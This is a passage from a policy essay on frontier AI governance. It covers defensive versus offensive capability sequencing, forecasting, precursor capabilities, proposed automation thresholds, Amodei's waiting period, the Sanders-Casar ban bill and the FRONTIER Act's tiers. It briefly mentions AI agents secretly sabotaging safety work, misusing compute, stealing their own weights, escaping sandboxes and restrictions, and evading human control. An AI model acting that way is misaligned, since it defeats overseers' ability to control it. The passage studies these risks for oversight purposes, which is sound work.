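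That seems to justify using AI for safety research, but not putting off the research until AI can do it. People will need a way to check whether an AI system's safety work is sound, and they can't safely rely on the same system to develop those checks. They may have little time to develop them, since Anthropic was unsure in August how much AI had already sped up its research.

### When attack and defence need the same ability

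Developing defensive capabilities before offensive ones is difficult when both depend on the same ability. Anthropic couldn't have built the defensive ability of Mythos Preview first, because a model that can find a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. It could only choose who used the model first. In cybersecurity, sequencing therefore mostly means controlling access, which a developer can do only until someone else has a comparable model.

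General-purpose models make the problem worse because they tend to gain many abilities together. A developer that improves a model's programming to help with drug discovery may also make it better at hacking. Sandberg concedes that differential development works best for technologies with direct, predictable effects and is less likely to work for general-purpose ones. Fist and colleagues reply that AI still advances unevenly, and that better data could bring forward particular uses, such as detecting new viruses. Their argument is more convincing for specialised systems than for frontier language models, whose abilities have often surprised their developers.

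Access to a new tool also helps only those who use it. Attackers can adopt one at once, whereas a hospital may need a budget, new staff and a plan for keeping its machines running while it updates them. Even an organisation with strong reasons to adopt a safety technology can resist it. Sandberg recounts that the American military took years to start using the electronic locks on its nuclear weapons properly, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

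Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can examine and change their own source code, which most attackers can't, and they can often use newer models than attackers have. For example, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, as better at finding flaws. Toner expects the newest models to offer some protection against attacks with older ones, but only if people build them into widely used products. Better models also do little for maintainers who already can't keep up with the reports from an existing model.

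### Could planners choose the wrong order?

Bostrom's preferences show how hard it is to pick the right order. He assumed that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of nanotechnological weapons and the arrival of defences against them. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped the weapons more than the defences. Nielsen suspects that few people would now describe work on superintelligence as a way to reduce risk, and wonders whether such judgements just follow whatever danger people are discussing at the time.

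Nielsen also shows that people often disagree about whether a technology is defensive. President Reagan's proposed missile shield would have protected Americans from nuclear attack, but many analysts thought it could make war more likely, because a country that feared retaliation less might be more willing to strike first. Bostrom recommended surveillance as a way to reduce many risks, while others see it mainly as a tool of tyranny. Experts can also overlook a military use. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, and American engineers later used it to build a stealth bomber.

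Bostrom warned in 2015 that if one funder supported a beneficial area of biotechnology, others might move their money to related but more dangerous work.

Sandbrink and colleagues accept that the approach depends on predicting a technology's effects and influencing its timing, but conclude that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg adds that people often agree more about what makes a technology safer than about whether it is good overall. He also argues that if a protective project is beneficial, only one of many possible funders has to recognise this. But one mistaken funder is also enough to start a harmful project that looks protective.

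These replies work best for modest measures. Few people would object to faster software patching or better detection of new viruses, even if they disagree about AI. It is much harder to justify holding back a useful capability for years because a planner expects another technology to make it safe.

### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for the view that AI is a "normal technology", would rely much less on controlling who gets AI. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Stopping the spread of dangerous models depends on a single barrier that one cheaper training method could break. Resilience spreads protection across many organisations and works wherever an attack comes from.

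Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of cybersecurity. For years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding some kinds of software flaw, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems, and software became more secure. The US government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s but eventually had to give up. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet was chaotic for a while, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites, and that AI could bring another such period.

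They consider Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies also need help. They would fund AI-assisted security testing for these organisations and pay outsiders who report flaws in a wider range of systems. In biology, they would improve the screening of DNA orders and track dangerous materials, since an attacker needs much more than information from a model. These measures would help even if planners misjudged which capability would come next.

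Kapoor and Narayanan think reviews before a model's release could give defenders useful time, but they estimate that limiting access gains at most a few months. For longer delays, governments would need increasingly intrusive powers over open-weight models and research. Nielsen is more favourable to partial restrictions. He compares them to locks on a house, which are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar.

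The case for resilience is weakest where defences are slow. Fist and colleagues think faster defence may be enough in cybersecurity, but that parts of biology favour the attacker. For example, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne viruses take much longer to install than a virus takes to spread. If such a defence took 36 months, a three-month head start and a six-month lag would leave 27 months of exposure. Fist and colleagues therefore also support restrictions on some biological capabilities, including checks on customers who order DNA.

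Resilience also needs a government that can carry it out. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has invested little in it, and that it requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies. The government can much more easily issue an order to one AI company, as the Commerce Department did in June. Toner, who largely shares their view, warns that if several dangerous abilities arrive within a few years, even an urgent programme of defences may be too slow.

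## Can the order be predicted, and can rules be tied to it?

A law that responds to the order in which AI capabilities arrive requires more foresight than resilience does. Lawmakers would need a fair idea of which capabilities will arrive before others. If they also wanted to change the order, developers would need a way to advance one capability without advancing the rest.

### Do abilities rise together?

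People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the scores share a general factor. Researchers have found a similar pattern in language models. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (David Ilić, 2023) analysed the scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found that a single factor accounted for 85 percent of the variance. Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong general factor again in 2024, with 591 models and 12 tests. By contrast, *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension, and the basic skill of predicting text) described the results of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one.

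The 85 percent figure probably overstates how strongly abilities correlate among frontier models. If six-year-olds and adults took the same tests, the adults would do better on nearly all of them, and the general factor would look very large. A leaderboard that mixes tiny models with huge ones inflates the factor in the same way. The few models that interest a regulator are much closer to each other in general ability, so their particular strengths account for more of the differences between them. These studies also predate today's models and weren't about dangerous abilities.

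METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared domains in another way, by the length of the tasks that a model has an even chance of completing. Length here is the time a skilled person would need. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models managed tasks of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and that length was doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen, the tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter but were lengthening at a similar rate. If the length doubles every four months, the gap amounts to a lag of 21 to 27 months, so two abilities can improve at the same rate and still reach the same level about two years apart. In a more recent example, GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking but scored below the line on all four biology tests for that level.

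A simple model shows why the general factor matters for policy. Suppose a model's skill at some task is

A = λ × G + S

A model's skill at a task is λG + S, where G is its general ability, λ is how strongly the task depends on that ability, and S is whatever comes from special data, tools or training. Suppose λ is 1 for both hacking and software repair, and a model becomes dangerous at hacking when its skill reaches 70 and useful for repair at 75. With no special training for either task, the danger comes first. A developer that can add 10 points to repair skill alone reverses the order, because repair then becomes useful when G is 65. If special training adds only 2 points, repair becomes useful when G is 73, and the danger still comes first. Nobody can then change the order, so the only options are to slow the rise of G, which delays useful capabilities too, or to prepare for the danger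 to come first.

### How well have forecasts done?

The worst forecasting error was in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Most of the experts did not expect an AI model to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that a model released in April 2025 had already done so.

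In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute expected no model released in 2026 to break into its Zero Energy network, and two did.

Forecasts about AI research have been closer, perhaps because they mostly extended a measured trend. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) projected that by early 2027 AI agents might complete software tasks that take an expert a full working week. Progress has since sped up. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) cites METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Extending the older trend would have underestimated those models. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which the forecaster Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, AI assistants make a leading company's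 algorithmic progress 50 percent faster by early 2026. METR measured something different, but the scenario seems to have been off by months at most. The dates of its boldest predictions, beginning with a superhuman programmer in March 2027, have yet to arrive.

These are a handful of forecasts about milestones that happened to be easy to check, so they don't give a reliable error rate. They do suggest that errors of a year or more are normal. For a rule about order, what matters is the error in the gap between two dates. If each date has a typical error (standard deviation) of σ, and the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the gap is

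σ_gap = σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

Suppose a forecaster expects a defence 12 months before an attack, with a typical error of 18 months on each date. If the two errors are unrelated, the typical error in the gap is about 25 months and, assuming normally distributed errors, the predicted order is wrong 32 percent of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the typical error in the gap falls to 8 months and the order is wrong 7 percent of the time. A strong general factor would produce this kind of correlation, because a surprise in general ability moves every date in the same direction. The order is therefore easier to predict, but harder to change, when abilities rise together more closely.

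### Precursor capabilities

A rule can also be tied to the order in which abilities appear without anyone forecasting when they will. Apollo Research proposes that developers and governments watch for "precursory capabilities", which it describes as "but for" skills because the dangerous act would be impossible without them. Apollo arranges them in zones that run from basic skills to a red line.

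Developers would report a precursor as soon as they found it, before releasing the model, to a government AI safety institute or a similar body such as the EU's AI Office. The institute would restrict the information more tightly the closer the precursor was to the red line, and would warn its counterparts abroad if they could keep the information secret. Companies could also use precursors as finer-grained triggers in their own safety frameworks. Apollo proposes that standards bodies eventually define the precursors, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, working out an initial consensus.

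Suppose the red line is breaking into a well-defended network without human help. One possible set of zones is:

| Zone | Test result | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Distant | Finds a known flaw in source code | Record the result and test again later in training |
| Nearer | Writes a working exploit for a known flaw | Tell the national institute, which warns its counterparts |
| Close | Takes over several machines in an undefended test network | Protect the model against theft and restrict access |
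| Red line | Breaks into a hardened network unaided | No wider use until the safeguards pass a review |

In March, a developer tests a partly trained model and finds that it can write exploits for known flaws. The developer tells the institute, and power companies learn that they should start their security work sooner. The developer also starts building safeguards, which will take four months. If the model reaches the red line in September, the safeguards will have been ready since July. Without the precursor, the developer would have started building them in September and finished in January.

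All this assumes that precursors come first. A model can't reach the red line without a necessary skill, but a skill may be necessary only for the way people usually do something. A model could get into a network with a stolen password and never write an exploit, and then the second row of the table would give no warning. Regulators would therefore still have to test for the red line itself, even in models that lacked a supposed precursor.

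A model can also gain a precursor and the dangerous ability almost together, as when models suddenly cross a threshold in multi-step tests. Suppose the precursor appears in month 2 and the dangerous ability in month 8, and the developer tests every four months. The test in month 4 finds the precursor, which leaves four months to prepare. If progress is twice as fast, the precursor appears in month 1 and the dangerous ability in month 4, so the same test finds both. Developers can test more often or watch for an earlier precursor. But every leading model already has the earliest precursors, such as the ability to write software, so testers learn little from them about which models are close to gaining the dangerous ability.

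### Automated research as a deadline

Automated AI research would speed up everything else, so it would also shorten the warning from any precursor. Clymer and colleagues' proposal, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, sets two thresholds.

A developer crosses Threshold One when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". By definition, giving up the agents in its software research would then reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then, the developer should understand how it trains and tests its models, and how it knows they are safe, well enough that an AI agent couldn't secretly sabotage the safety work. It should also be able to detect agents that misuse its computers, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run.

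Threshold Two is the point at which agents with little compute could quickly raise AI to catastrophic abilities, enough to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. "Quickly" means within about a year, with help from at most a handful of people with general technical skills. "Little compute" means less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training. The largest run known in 2026 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the limit could be nearly 5 × 10^28 FLOP. By this point, developers should promptly tell their governments about catastrophic risks that emerge inside the company, and should be able to keep both spies and the AI itself from stealing their software.

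Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They are deadlines for having safeguards ready, most of which take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that waited until it reached a threshold to start preparing would be too late. Clymer and colleagues propose no specific metric for the second threshold because they doubt anyone could specify in advance what evidence would show whether rapid improvement would continue or level off.

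### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each company, and would limit how fast AI improves itself.

Amodei points out that companies have used AI to help build AI for years, for example to write code that filters data. He wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Under his proposed speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para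 frenar la IA de frontera*. The wait is therefore a rule about order, since each new model would work on safety before it worked on its successor. The exemption will need careful drafting, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

A wait delays progress by less than its full length, because the company keeps working with its old model. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one. During a 60-day wait, the company does work that the new model would have finished in 40 days, so it loses 20 days. Over six generations of models, it loses about four months, or about six months if each wait is 90 days.

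In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gets similar results from a much more detailed model. He estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Exempting small improvements could create a large loophole. If the law counted only gains of 20 percent or more as significant, a developer could improve its model by 15 percent five times in a row and double its ability without ever having to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that went through a full wait.

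Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days. It also postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January, partly using the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up, while the postponed training run delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the offer is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He compares AI developers to someone driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who needs to stop, not just slow down.

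Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would forgo great benefits, and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Competition also limits his own plan, because a wait of 60 to 90 days is nearly as long as the best public models' three-month lead over open-weight ones, although the progress lost in each wait would be smaller. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore wants an immediate pause followed by an international deal.

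Amodei and Lifland also disagree about compute. Diario TI reports that Amodei would let an agency block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and that he gives no values for the thresholds. Lifland would cap the compute that companies use for AI research. He expects any decision to block a model to involve contested judgements, because no one can yet assess the risks well. Enforcing a cap would only require counting chips and hours, but the cap would slow useful research as much as dangerous research unless the law made exceptions, and deciding on those would again require contested judgements.

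### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

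Sanders and Casar narrowed their bill's definition of superintelligence during September. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance "across most domains" or be able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

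The bill's list of precursors matters more for existing models. Reason quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by six examples. The first is the ability to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics. Penalties include up to 20 years in prison and apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations.

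Apollo's precursors are skills that a dangerous ability requires, so their absence is reassuring. The bill covers skills that might lead to superintelligence, a far larger group that could include writing good software. Apollo's precursors also mostly trigger a report to a government institute, while the bill's trigger a ban. A very early precursor is a reasonable basis for a report, even if it turns out to be a false alarm, but a poor basis for a prison sentence.

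Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they had done. It points out that the sponsors describe today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers, so by their own account the bill would outlaw models already in use. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, adds that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs and savings for families.

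Supporters could answer that this reach is intended. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites the agents that broke out of OpenAI's restrictions in July and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all once promised to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind. If these models are already too dangerous, a law that spared them would fail to serve its purpose. But then the bill is mainly a ban on current frontier AI, and its sponsors should defend it as one. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. That bill would need to define "recursive self-improvement", a term the present text uses once without defining.

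### How would anyone measure it?

The proposals all concern automated research, but each would require a different measurement:

| Proposal | What someone has to measure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold One | Whether losing AI agents would hurt more than losing half of the technical staff | Human understanding of safety work; detection of misused compute |
| Threshold Two | Whether agents could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year | Disclosure to government; strong security |
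| Amodei's wait | Whether a new model is significantly more capable | 60 to 90 days before it helps to build the next |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Whether a system can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Ban |

Anthropic has published the sort of figure such laws might use. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

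Anthropic might have reached Threshold One, which is about automating "most" research, even though 26 percent sounds well short of that. The threshold is defined by lost productivity, and losing Claude's help with the work that people lead might reduce Anthropic's productivity more than losing half of its staff would. No company will lay off half of its researchers to test this, so Clymer and colleagues suggest substitutes such as the amount of code that agents write, the length of the tasks they can complete, and staff surveys. The 26 percent figure is of little use for Amodei's wait, which depends on the difference between two models. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, Claude very probably had the banned trait in August. It may have had it in February, too, since the bill covers what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

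The AI-led share of research is also easy to distort. If a company has 100 projects, 26 of them led by AI, and its agents start 50 small projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, the AI-led share rises to 51 percent without replacing any human work. A company that wanted a low figure could have an employee approve each step and call the project human-led. Anthropic had no legal reason to lower its figure this way when it published its estimate, but a ban triggered by a high figure would give every developer such a reason. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a similar worry about mandatory risk reports, which he thinks any company could game.

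The share says surprisingly little about speed. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their old pace, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f / s)

With f at 0.26, the result cannot exceed 1.35, even if the AI works instantly. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Both figures could be right, because improvement on a set of tasks is different from research output. But they suggest that Claude was also speeding up the work people led themselves, which the 26 percent leaves out.

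Speed is closer to what worries lawmakers, and METR is at least a separate organisation. However, its estimate compares a series of finished models, so a trigger based on it would take effect only after the acceleration had begun. A combination is probably more practical. Controlled trials, in which staff do similar work with and without a new model, could give an early estimate, which outside evaluators could later check against the actual rate of improvement.

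### Building the brakes first

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes the ability to restrain AI from the decision to do so. He supports "building the brakes" so that governments and companies can slow down if they get stronger evidence that safety requires it. He argues that people who oppose this, but accept that some realistic scenarios call for restraint, are planning to die in those scenarios.

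More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies have signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter with a similar request that first appeared in July 2026. The signatories ask the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan interpret the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be very risky, and that an option to slow down is a good response. They remain uncertain about these claims but support measures that would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated.

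A common objection is that rivals will race ahead whatever anyone else does. Carlsmith replies with an example of two countries, in which the first to build superintelligence leads the world if humanity survives. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if one country gets there first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too, but if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent.

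The choice then depends on how bad the rival's leadership would be. Suppose extinction is worth 0, leading the world is worth 1, and living under the rival's leadership is worth v. If mutual restraint leads to an outcome halfway between the last two, restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + v) / 2 and rushing alone is worth 0.5, so restraint is better whenever v is above about 0.11. A government that believed the risk figures would therefore prefer rushing only if it regarded its rival's leadership as almost as bad as extinction. But Carlsmith acknowledges that a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary may rush regardless.

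He also acknowledges that restraint has risks. International controls could concentrate power over AI in a few hands or let authoritarian states get ahead. A long halt could also let potential progress accumulate and then arrive faster than people can adapt to it. He is more hopeful about regulation within one country, where a government can already impose rules on every company at once. He thinks a developer that might kill everyone should have to make at least as detailed a case for safety as a nuclear plant operator does.

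Slowing AI development also takes practice, which is partly why Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait, even though he considers it much too short. To observe the wait, the company has to decide which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. A law requiring a longer wait would need answers to the same questions.

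## How do rules combine compute, capability and company size?

Any rule that imposes a duty, such as a waiting period for new models, must define who it applies to. Few recent proposals use a single trigger. Most use compute to pick out models and revenue or spending to pick out companies, and many add a judgement of capability or risk for the strictest measures.

### The case for regulating companies

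Dean Ball, who had criticized compute thresholds, proposed an alternative with Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They suggest that duties could begin when a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier AI. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, in industries where risky products change quickly.

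A model's training compute doesn't reflect the risk that comes from the software around it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also note that a company can create danger without releasing a model. It might let a rival government steal its training methods, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Rules about the company can cover such failures, which rules about a model's properties tend to leave out.

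Inflation and industry growth gradually push more companies over a spending threshold, which is a milder version of the problem Ball found in fixed compute thresholds.

A small company can still build a dangerous model. Better methods could cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in a year or two. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that compute would cost about $7 million, far below any likely spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want company-based rules to be the only ones, and they think regulation's main task, at least for now, is to help policymakers understand new risks. Watching the biggest spenders is a good way to do that, but it does much less to stop older abilities from spreading.

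Companies can also restructure to avoid a revenue test. Suppose a laboratory spends $4 billion on AI over three years and sells the only licence for its model to a separate distributor for $45 million. The distributor then earns $3 billion from customers. A rule with a revenue threshold of $50 million wouldn't cover the laboratory. Lawmakers usually respond by counting companies under common control together, but this wouldn't help if the distributor were independent. A test based on spending is harder to avoid this way because somebody still has to pay for the chips.

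Financial measures are also slow to take effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of certain AI systems. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and a company offering such a system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If that means the calendar year, a system that went on sale in March 2027 couldn't qualify before January 2028. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra in about three months, so a system could be out of date before the law applied to it, unless regulators treated successive versions as one system.

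The July break-in at Hugging Face would have fallen outside the same bill for another reason. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the break-in began in an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released.

### Joining the tests with "and" or "or"

A law that combines triggers can apply when a company meets all of them or when it meets any one. Suppose a compute test and a revenue test each catch 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones, and that their errors are unrelated.

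| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80% | 10% |
| Both tests required | 64% | 1% |
| Either test sufficient | 96% | 19% |

A rule that covers only models meeting both tests exempts nearly all the harmless models but misses more than a third of the dangerous ones. In practice, the gap between requiring both tests and accepting either would probably be smaller, because the tests' errors are related. Cheap training runs often come from companies with little revenue, so the two tests tend to miss the same models, and accepting either one adds less protection than the table implies.

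### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The most detailed American attempt to combine the tests is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

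The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. The bill applies to a developer as soon as it starts to train such a model, and any further duties depend on its finances.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
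| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator, with a report at least every six months |

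The bill's lowest tier has no financial test, so a small company with a very large model has to publish a report, though not a full safety framework. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft that preceded the bill included a revenue threshold for "frontier developers", so the sponsors seem to have dropped it in July.

The American bill's count of operations covers some modified models that the European rules would normally miss, but it may also cover developers who make only very small changes. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company modifies it using another 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the modified model appears to qualify as a frontier model under the American bill. In the EU, a modification that small wouldn't normally make the second company responsible for the model. Because the American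 bill sets no minimum size for a modification, a university that slightly adjusted an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might also become a frontier developer, unless regulators or courts read the definition more narrowly.

The upper tiers require both revenue and spending, which leaves out some companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover. A research company that had spent $5 billion on AI but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. The 36-month window delays the duties of a fast-growing company. One that spends $50 million a month takes 20 months to reach $1 billion, and then has 90 days to publish its framework. The window can also keep a company in a higher tier for months or years after it cuts its spending.

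The bill adds together the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, which should prevent the simplest kinds of restructuring. However, its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so lawyers could argue about whether a directly owned subsidiary counts. The drafters presumably did not intend this ambiguity.

### Where capability comes in

The bill does not use a capability test to decide which companies it covers. Capability matters in the second tier, where a developer must identify in its framework the "risk thresholds" it uses to judge whether a model has an ability that could pose a catastrophic risk. These are closer to what Koessler and colleagues call capability thresholds. The developer must explain how it uses the results of these assessments to decide whether to release a model or use it internally, and must have a third party assess the chance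 that a model will exceed the thresholds.

As in California, the developer chooses the thresholds, but a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review those requirements every year. The under secretary could rule out some weak frameworks, though how many would depend on how specific the requirements were.

The largest developers would also need a licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. To get a licence, an evaluator must submit its proposed tests and a plan for keeping them up to date. It loses the licence if progress in AI makes its methods obsolete. This is sensible because tests become saturated as AI improves, and evaluators can replace them without waiting for Congress.

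Evaluators must judge whether a developer's safeguards ensure that the expected benefits of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is harder than testing what the model can do. Unlike the British limit for nuclear plants, this standard sets no maximum risk. If two models have the same chance of causing a disaster, the more useful one could pass while the other failed. Evaluators would also have to estimate the benefits of a general-purpose model, which few safety experts are trained to do.

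An evaluator can recommend corrections but can't impose them. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the evaluator then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. If the evaluator decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The under secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. At least once every two years, the under secretary would have to consider whether an increase was warranted. A new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

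This restriction is probably meant to keep an agency from extending regulation to smaller companies without a vote in Congress, though the bill gives no reason for it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the agency's rulemaking authority as "narrow", and the sponsors have stressed that they want to regulate only the largest developers. Because officials can only raise the threshold, a start-up that plans a training run below 10^26 operations also knows that they can't bring it into scope halfway through.

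The restriction fits badly with the bill's criteria. The thresholds are supposed to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and the under secretary must take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", which can be a reason to lower the compute threshold. An official who found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous could publish that finding but could not lower the threshold to cover them.

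Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for that ability falls threefold a year, a new model with it could be below the threshold after about eight months. If the compute falls tenfold a year, this could happen in less than four months. Both would happen well before the first two-year review, which could only widen the gap. The European Commission can change its threshold in either direction and can designate a single model below it, while the FRONTIER Act has no such exception.

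The amount of compute needed to meet the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million cost test rises as computing gets cheaper, even if nobody changes the law. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the test corresponds to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If computing prices halved, it would correspond to about 2.9 × 10^26. A threshold in dollars spares smaller companies as chips improve, but it also means that models with a given dangerous ability can fall outside the rules sooner.

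### Emergency orders

The bill's strictest power depends on risk and applies to frontier developers in every tier. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That harm must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control.

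"Imminent" may be a weaker condition than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any "foreseeable and material" risk of such harm. On a literal reading, a risk can be present today even if the attack is years away. A secretary who wanted to act early could rely on this reading, but a developer would reply that it makes "imminent" meaningless.

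The order must describe the risk, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. A provisional order can take effect before the secretary makes a full finding, but it lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the secretary must justify the order with evidence.

These rules would have given Anthropic much better protection in June 2026 than it had under the Commerce Department's letter, but not necessarily a shorter shutdown. If a developer asked for a hearing the day after receiving a provisional order, the secretary would have until day 31 to decide, and the order could continue until day 38, while the June controls kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days. The developer could also apply to have the order lifted and would have to get an answer within 14 days. But no court could review a provisional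 order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims.

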